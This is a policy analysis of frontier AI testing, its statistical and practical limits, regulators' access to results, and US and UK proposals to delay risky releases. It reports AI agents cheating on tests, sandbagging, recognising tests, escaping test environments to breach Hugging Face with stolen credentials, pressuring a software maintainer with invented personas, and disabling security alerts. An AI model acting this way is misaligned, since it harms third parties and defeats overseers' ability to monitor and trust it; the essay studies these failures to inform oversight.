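Frontier testers and sector regulators both hold information they can't publish. AISI has kept its biological results secret, and the American test for covered models is classified. Bailey told MPs he could describe banks' preparations only in general terms, because information about individual firms is confidential. Both kinds of secrecy are reasonable, because a list of weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker.

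Combining what testers and regulators know is harder. AISI may know that a new model is unusually good at exploiting a certain type of software, and the Bank of England may know which banks depend on that software, without either having the other's information. In Britain the NCSC is the obvious body to connect the two, because it reviews some of AISI's work and belongs to the Bank of England's forum. Adding AISI to the forum would also help. Firms need to know what kind of attack has become easier and how soon they should prepare for it, but they don't need the test questions.

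### Tests unlike real use

The Bank of England acknowledged that AISI's cyber tests in the spring, which had no active defenders, were a limited guide to an attack on a well-defended bank. They are even less useful for judging an assistant for customers in debt, because that assistant's mistakes would probably involve charges and repayment plans.

Sector regulators have more realistic tests. In CBEST, a Bank of England scheme, specialists use intelligence about real attackers to imitate an attack on a firm's live systems. The Bank is updating the scheme to reflect what attackers can now do. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), it will also include frontier AI in its 2027 cyber stress test, which examines how firms and the wider sector would respond to disruption and restore services. Another exercise, planned for December 2026, will rehearse how the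 financial authorities would handle several AI-related incidents at once.

Firms have reason to take these exercises seriously. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years. AISI's findings can make the imitation attackers more realistic, and AISI can learn from the exercises which defences its simulated networks lack. But a stress test in 2027 will be of limited use if its scenario is based on 2026 models, so the Bank will need AISI's latest results when it writes the scenario.

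### Who pays when the model is wrong?

Responsibility tends to fall on the last firm in the chain. If a human agent goes beyond a client's instructions, the agent may be liable. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the bank using it would probably be liable instead, Bailey told MPs. He stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the courts had hardly tested the question. The bank might try to recover its losses from the developer, but that would depend on a contract the developer probably wrote.

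If the bank is responsible, customers know whom to complain to, and the bank has a reason to limit what its agent can do. But, as in the case of the rejected job applicant Ms Smith, the developer is under little pressure to repair the fault unless enough customers threaten to leave.

The British government can reduce the problem by designating a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to the sector. MPs had criticised delays in using this power. In July 2026 the Treasury was about to designate the first four companies, and the PRA was preparing to supervise them. The regime is meant to keep services running, so it would help more when a model becomes unavailable than when the model gives a customer bad advice. In October the Chancellor asked the Financial Policy Committee to monitor the regime and the risk from many firms relying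 on the same suppliers, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim against its manufacturer, and in some cases against the maker of a faulty component. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so they would not compensate a customer who lost money because an AI assistant misstated the terms of a loan.

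### Do regulators have the technical staff?

An MP asked Benjamin in July whether the Bank of England had the staff and knowledge to hold technology suppliers to account. Benjamin replied that the PRA had whole divisions of specialists in operational resilience. Their knowledge of how payment systems fail and recover is relevant, but it does not mean they can judge a frontier developer's evaluations.

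Bailey illustrated the difficulty himself when he told the same hearing that recent models had advanced so fast because they were "self-learning". The Bank had been more careful in its report the previous week, which said that developers were using models to speed up parts of AI research but that fully autonomous self-improvement remained unproven. Bailey acknowledged the limits of his knowledge, but regulators make decisions based on such explanations, and most have far fewer specialists to correct them than the Bank does.

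AISI has only about 100 technical staff, so it cannot lend a team to every regulator. It could more easily write a short version of each major report for regulators, explaining what has changed and which firms should care. Temporary staff exchanges would help both sides, because AISI's researchers are unlikely to know how long a bank needs to repair its payment system.

### Bailey's call for international testing

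On 26 November 2026 Bailey called for greater international cooperation, especially with China, to test new AI models before and after their release (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). "AI does not stop at the borders," he said. He had already written in July that the Bank wanted stronger coordination of tests before wider deployment (*Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*). In August he told the G20 that many countries had no procedures for the release of frontier models (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In September he argued that governments had to understand and control powerful systems before they turned to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*).

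Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and his reasoning comes from banking. Banks in different countries lend to each other and use the same software, so a country that protects only its own banks remains exposed to failures elsewhere. Britain's experience supports him, because British banks were still waiting for Mythos Preview at the end of May even though AISI had tested it.

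China is the most important country to include because its developers publish the best open-weight models. It is also the hardest to include. In the same month as Bailey's appeal, the NCSC said China was probably the country best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on Britain's infrastructure. Neither side will want to show the other its best cyber tests. They could more easily agree to warn each other when a model passes a certain level of ability, without revealing the tasks used to test it. Such a warning would help banks only if the testers passed it on to financial regulators in time for firms to repair their systems.

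## How much can a test before release show?

If governments agreed to test models together, as Bailey wants, they would still have to decide how far to trust the results. A test can understate or overstate what a model can do, and it can miss behaviour that appears once in thousands of uses. It can also come too late, because some models have done harm while their developers were still testing them. Its results can go out of date if people give the model new tools or retrain it months after the testers have finished.

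### When a model fails a task it could do

A model that fails to break into a simulated network may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little computing time, poor tools or a faulty task. Computing time matters more than it used to. Extra tokens hardly helped the two open models in the 2025 joint exercise, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit. That summer AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. The last effect is a problem for governments, which use such trends to judge how soon they will face a dangerous model.

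AISI also found that better scaffolding consistently raised models' scores on its cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. An attacker with more time than the testers may build better scaffolding than they did.

Faulty tasks are harder to notice. AISI set up some runs wrongly in the July 2026 cyber test in which agents attacked real organisations. The agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). An agent that stayed within the task might have given up, and its low score would have looked like a lack of skill.

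A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025 AISI had found that models could do this when prompted, but had no evidence that any had tried it spontaneously, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a model that was good at sandbagging would look like a weak model. AISI has used an "auditing game", in which one team hides a behaviour and another looks for it, to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

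Some scores are too high because the model cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds the answer in a stray file, for instance, can get the same mark as one that solves the problem. Testers therefore have to examine how the model got its answer, and AISI has released a program called Transect to help them follow an agent's work.

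### Does the model know it is in a test?

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and took some precautions to limit what it could learn. AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute and a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows it is running at AISI could reasonably guess that it is being tested.

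OpenAI has studied how such guesses affect behaviour by comparing how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar situations in real use. According to *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the test itself, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", respected warnings less often in tests than in real use, though many people would expect models to behave better when they know someone is testing them. One possible reason is that the models assumed the testers wanted them to get past the obstacle.

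Models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to help choose the safer of two versions, but could not rely on it to predict how often that version would ignore a warning.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. AISI could not be certain when, in July, its agents understood that they were acting against real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. If they did believe it, being better at telling tests from reality might have prevented the attacks. The same ability would also have made later tests easier for them to recognise.

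Developers can make their tests more realistic. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and that each generation of models is better at spotting them.

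### Too little time, and tests that wear out

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, says that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release. Testers can use these interfaces to give a model tasks, but they cannot see what its developer's staff allow it to do or who checks its work. They also have to work fast. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, for example, took four days.

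Testers who are short of time tend to use simple tests. Anthropic warned in a paper on 13 November that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model may respond properly at first and then give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context.

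Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run. The next model can't improve on that success rate, so AISI will have to make the network harder or compare models by how quickly and cheaply they finish.

Safeguard tests can become outdated even if nobody changes the model. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This gave developers good reason to retest even safeguards that had passed every test in January.

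### A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake, such as deleting a customer's records, once in every 10,000 runs on average. If testers run it 1,000 times and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once is:

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

Testers would therefore have only about a 10% chance of finding the fault. If customers then use the model a million times, the developer should expect it to happen 100 times:

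1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

The testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. That is feasible with short questions but expensive with agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy is $168 per run, so 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. Its median time is 15.4 hours, so AISI would need to run about 4,800 copies of the network at once to finish in four days.

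The same mathematics limits what testers can claim when they don't find a fault. After 1,000 clean runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs in less than about 0.3% of runs. A rate just below that would mean almost 3,000 faults in a million uses.

Small samples can miss more common behaviour too. In AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in 1 of 35 runs. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs on The Last Ones. If Sol's true rate was 1 in 35, a test of ten runs would miss the behaviour about three times in four. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of 43 runs, and at that rate ten runs would miss it about one time in ten.

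These figures are rough because the July runs were not independent. AISI reported that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Real use can also differ from the tests. If a fault appears only when a model has a particular tool, no number of runs without that tool will reveal it.

OpenAI searches for rare failures with auditor agents that are given a lot of computing power. The agents change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI reports that they have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Searching this way is much more efficient than waiting for an accident, but it doesn't show how often accidents would happen, because the agents deliberately look for the conditions that cause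 them.

### Harm during testing

Testing before release is meant to find dangers before they reach the public, but in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had entered other organisations' systems while they were being tested.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models exploited a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. They were looking for the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, and took more than 17,000 actions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). Hugging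 Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale by then, and the US government had cleared it for release. But the version that attacked Hugging Face had weaker safeguards than the one customers used, so the clearance was no evidence that OpenAI could test the model safely. In Anthropic's case, four versions of Claude breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

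AISI's accident happened the same month. Its agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

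AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but it reduced the evidence AISI could collect while companies were releasing powerful new models.

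### Internal deployment

A model can do harm before release even if nobody is testing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that staff may misuse the model, a thief may copy it, or it may act harmfully on its own. Developers' own agents may also have more access to tools, computing power and internal systems than customers' agents.

OpenAI has disclosed an example in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A hacking test would be unlikely to reveal this problem, which came from a misunderstanding and from the agent's ability to turn the alerts off.

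On 12 October, AISI published guidance on weaknesses of this kind, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It concluded that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI proposes working with developers on new practices and controls that could later inform formal standards. Although AISI is not trying to impose requirements, the guidance is a significant admission from an institute best known for testing models before release.

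In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including a lack of safety evidence before release and insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment. Testing the final version more thoroughly would help with the lack of evidence but do little about the insufficient controls.

The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluators, who could examine internal use directly. The heads of frontier companies committed to hosting them in September 2026. GovAI recommends that they start by examining how companies monitor internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and how well the models are aligned. It wants continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

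Embedded evaluations may not be very useful if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to their findings, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders would find it hardest to check whether a company had acted on the findings, so the public reports should cover that too.

### Changes after release

A model that passed its tests can become more dangerous after release if its developer gives it new tools or trains it further. More training may, for example, make the model less likely to refuse requests that it reliably refused during testing.

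OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The duty to revise after such changes is probably more useful than the scheduled review, because a developer can connect a model to a new tool long before the next review.

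Nobody can impose such a review on every copy of an open-weight model. In October 2026 AISI published a study of filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but that fine-tuning might undo it. Testers who examined only the published version would therefore overestimate the safeguard. They should also fine-tune a copy and measure how much of the missing ability returns.

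### Testing during training, and safety cases

A developer can test a model several times, not only at the end. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now thinks frontier training should be done without live internet access. OpenAI's staff also track signs of misaligned behaviour during training, and can change or pause a run.

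OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it must do so during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. But OpenAI's own staff decide which level a model has reached, so the rule depends on their judgement and their willingness to accept a delay. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence of that willingness.

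A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. In simplified form, such an argument could go like this:

1. Describe the attack that would cause serious harm and the skills it requires.
2. Choose tasks that test those skills.
3. Show that the model fails the tasks even with good tools and plenty of computing time.
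4. Rule out other explanations for the failures, such as faulty software or sandbagging.
5. Show that the model would still fall short after the improvements that users are likely to make.

The main benefit is that a critic can see which step is weak. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy would make the third step very hard to defend. OpenAI would have to argue instead that the model's safeguards prevent harm, which is a harder case to make because somebody may discover a new attack on them.

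In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. The company doubts it can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

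A company that writes the case for its own model can also choose claims that are easy to support. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Evaluators should also be free to point out claims the developer has left out.

### Margins, staged release and monitoring

Many companies state in their safety policies that they intend to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Testers will sometimes underestimate them anyway, so a developer can require stronger safeguards before test results reach the level considered dangerous. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it completes 50% of a set of cyber tasks. If testers think that better tools could add 15 percentage points and further training another 10, the developer should require stronger safeguards at 25%.

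Testers can measure part of the margin by giving the model more computing time and seeing how far its score rises. They have to guess at the rest, which depends on things such as what attackers will invent. A large margin also restricts some models that would have done no harm.

A staged release lets a developer learn from real use before everyone has access. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within the first 30,000, but somebody has to notice it. If monitoring catches only half of the fault's occurrences, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 78%. The first partners may also use the model more carefully than the public will.

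OpenAI notes other limits to monitoring: rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss misbehaviour, and its researchers' work may not resemble what customers do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### Incident reports

Incident reports let testers learn from failures at other organisations. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

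Near misses are useful to study because serious accidents are rare. An agent that almost escapes may reveal the same weakness as one that succeeds. The three agencies advise companies to keep detailed records and to check that new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. They also invite companies to share information about incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA.

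Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British government has said it will amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plan placed no obligations on AI developers. She told ITPro that reporting was still under consideration and might apply only to the victims, meaning operators of essential services.

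Her objection is strong. Hugging Face could report that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI had the records of what its models had done and why. A reporting system that left out developers would collect evidence of damage but often miss the cause.

### Clean, worrying and missing results

A clean test result justifies a narrow claim, such as that the model did not complete a certain attack with certain tools and a certain amount of computing time. It cannot establish that the model is safe. Together with other evidence, it can support giving the model to a small group of partners, but it is a weaker basis for publishing the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall them. Testers should repeat the test when the model, its tools or the known methods of attack change.

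A worrying result can be stronger evidence than a reassuring one. If testers have ruled out cheating and faults in the test, a single success proves that a model can do a task, even if it failed many other attempts. This is enough to justify repairs, another test and a warning to defenders. A severe danger can justify delaying the release, though a delay achieves less if models already on sale can do the same thing. But one success doesn't show how often the danger would arise in normal use. After its July accident, AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely they were elsewhere.

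A missing test result supports no conclusion about a model's safety. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it, ITPro reported. AISI's lack of findings therefore did not suggest that the model was safe. A bank preparing its defences would be wise to assume that an untested model is at least as capable as the version before it.

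Outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has tested a model, because an assessment that CAISI keeps private looks the same to them as no assessment. Testers could avoid much of this confusion without revealing tasks or results by publishing the name of each version they test, the test dates and the types of risk they examined.

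## Who should be able to delay a release?

British and American testers who find a serious danger in a model can warn its developer but cannot make the developer delay the release. Any law that changed this would have to settle who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody decides in time. Allowing the release by default would expose the public to any dangers an overworked agency had missed, while blocking it by default would lose the developer sales and might make other companies wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their own software.

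### Leaving the decision to the developer

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, relies first on the developer's own judgement. Section 4 requires a large developer to publish a framework that sets out its risk thresholds, how it checks models against them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. An outside auditor checks each year whether the company has followed the framework. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as another violation.

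The developer knows the model best and can hold it back within hours, before any outsider has seen it. But the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own plan, so a lenient plan would pass, as it would under California's law. Developers assured a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

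Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues in his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the country cannot count on every company to work with the government as readily as Anthropic did. He accepts that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed how quickly a responsible company will do so.

### A tester with regulatory powers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter system in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require models to be tested in a new Department of Energy programme before going on the market, Biometric Update reported.

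The bill gives much less detail on what should follow a bad result. The department would gather evidence, then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. It would be due within 360 days and could propose a new agency or even nationalisation, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out. MIRI, a research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, supports the bill.

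Testing models before writing detailed rules is sensible when the science is this new. But until Congress acted on the plan, it would be unclear whether an alarming test result could stop a sale.

Putting testing and regulation in one body lets the people who understand the results decide whether to delay a release. But companies would probably cooperate less freely with testers who could block a product.

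The testers would also find it harder to admit mistakes. AISI disclosed its set-up error in the Zero Energy test, but that would have been much more awkward if it had used the test to keep a model off the market.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed when the last Congress ended.

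### A regulator separate from AISI

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee devoted a section of its November 2026 report to the "power to stop" a model, which no British body has. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator distinct from AISI. SCL describes how the MPs would divide the work:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept.
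- AISI supplies the technical evidence.
- The regulator enforces the limits. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

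OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's tests. Under the committee's plan, AISI would have reported the Zero Energy results to the regulator, which would then have had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards brought the danger below the limit that ministers had set. AISI could have advised on how easily an attacker might get past the safeguards, but it would not have chosen the limit or signed any order to delay the release.

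This separation seems to be the plan's main strength. AISI could keep a cooperative relationship with companies, and a company disputing a decision would not be arguing with the people who ran the test. The separation would slow decisions somewhat, and the regulator would need its own specialists, who are scarce, to question AISI's findings. Ministers would also face heavy lobbying over the limits and could respond by leaving them vague.

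Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a single oversight body. One body would be easier for the public to find and for MPs to question. But if it absorbed AISI, testing and enforcement would no longer be separate.

British law could not stop a release elsewhere. A developer that disliked the regulator's terms could skip the British market, and people in Britain could still download an open-weight model published abroad.

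Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the promise in weaker terms, but the government has not introduced a bill. On 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked ministers how they assessed the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

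In late November Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, but they can decline it. By convention ministers reply to a select committee within two months, so their answer on the proposed regulator is due in mid-January 2027.

### Sixty days at the NSA

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models and the NSA would review each one before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

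Suppose the bill is law and a developer gives the NSA a new model on 1 March 2027, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. NSA staff look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They have 30 days, until 31 March, and can extend the review once by another 30 days, to 30 April.

If the NSA finishes its review on time and has no recommendations, the developer can release the model. If it recommends changes, such as stricter filters on requests to exploit software flaws, the developer generally has to make them before release. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model without waiting. Substantially modifying the model later would start another review.

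The 60-day deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers. But the models most likely to need longer are those with new and poorly understood abilities. A better rule might let the NSA ask a court for a short extension if it could point to a specific danger.

Even 60 days is long by the industry's standards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A full 60-day review that began on 22 September would still have been running when Astra was ready.

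The Federation of American Scientists objected that President Trump's June order has the NSA both set and apply the standard. Much of that objection also applies to Gottheimer's bill. The bill improves on the order a little by having the Commerce Department write the regulations, but Commerce would coordinate them with the NSA, whose staff would then examine the models and recommend changes.

The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure premises and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. However, the federation suggests that the Defense Department designate the centres, and the NSA, whose work they would be checking,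 is part of that department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

### Licensed private verifiers

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private firms called independent verification organisations. Only "very large" developers, the bill's top category, would have to hire one. The Commerce Department would license a verifier after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate.

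A verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. The process would then run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
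4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes the report with sensitive details removed.

The developer does not have to wait for any of these steps before it releases a model. The bill itself also does not require the developer to accept the verifier's recommendations, although the department's regulations could.

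The standard is also unusual. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths

By simple arithmetic, the model would pass if it were expected to save 11 lives. Many people would reject that trade-off, and the developer would have a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits.

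Like other paid auditors, verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are still independent. It also limits lawsuits against them over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary because few firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but these limits leave the possible loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

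### Emergency orders

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model's release, its internal use or even its development. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can apply for a hearing within the first ten, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the application. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. With one renewal, the maximum is:

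45 + 90 + 90 = 225 days

Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, which would make the order harder to evade through distillation.

The procedure would be much better than the unexplained export controls that Anthropic faced in June 2026. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order, normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, and send Congress a copy within three days. Section 8 would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

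Officials could still get around this by giving another reason. Like California's law, the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The software flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable to find might not have met that standard, so a future administration might use export controls again.

Because of the word "imminent", no official could use section 8 to delay a model's release if a verifier thought the model unacceptably dangerous but saw no present or impending catastrophe.

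The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This would help mainly with closed models.

### Are frontier models like medicines or aircraft?

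Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that the administration was studying an order requiring frontier models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the blog stephenvantran (2026). The comparison is good in some respects. A drug company knows far more about its product than patients do and profits from selling it, so the law makes the company produce the evidence.

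A law on frontier models could handle deadlines the way American drug law does. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, even if the agency misses its target of reviewing a standard application within about a year. Similarly, a developer could be allowed to release a model to a small group of partners if the regulator did not object by a deadline, but need the regulator's approval before releasing it to the public or publishing its weights.

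The comparison with drug approval fails because testing a general-purpose model can't provide the same kind of evidence as a drug trial. A drug treats a particular condition at a particular dose, and trial patients resemble those who will take it later, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Some of the worst harm would come from people deliberately misusing it. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. A model would often be obsolete by the end of a year-long review.

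Aircraft certification deals better with change. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, the factory's production system and each aircraft. It must also approve major design changes, and it can ground aircraft already in service. The AI equivalents would be new reviews for modified models and emergency orders for dangerous ones.

Aviation engineers can make predictions that AI testers cannot. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving this by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of known parts and their backups. Nobody can yet calculate a model's behaviour from its weights in this way. A certificate for a frontier model would therefore look like an aircraft's but rest on much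 weaker evidence.

Aviation also shows the risk of delegating safety certification. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the model for 20 months. Licensed AI verifiers would not be the developer's employees, which helps, but the Commerce Department would still need engineers who could tell when a verifier was wrong.

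### Who wants a government veto?

Anthropic had already asked for a legal process for blocking unsafe releases, and it has moved closest to accepting one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 and called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In a November essay reported by IBTimes UK, he proposed principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development, which would limit Anthropic as well as its rivals.

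OpenAI accepts government tests and outside evaluators, but it did not want the restricted release of GPT-5.6 to become the normal procedure. In effect, it supports more scrutiny but opposes routine government control over access, a position compatible with an emergency power.

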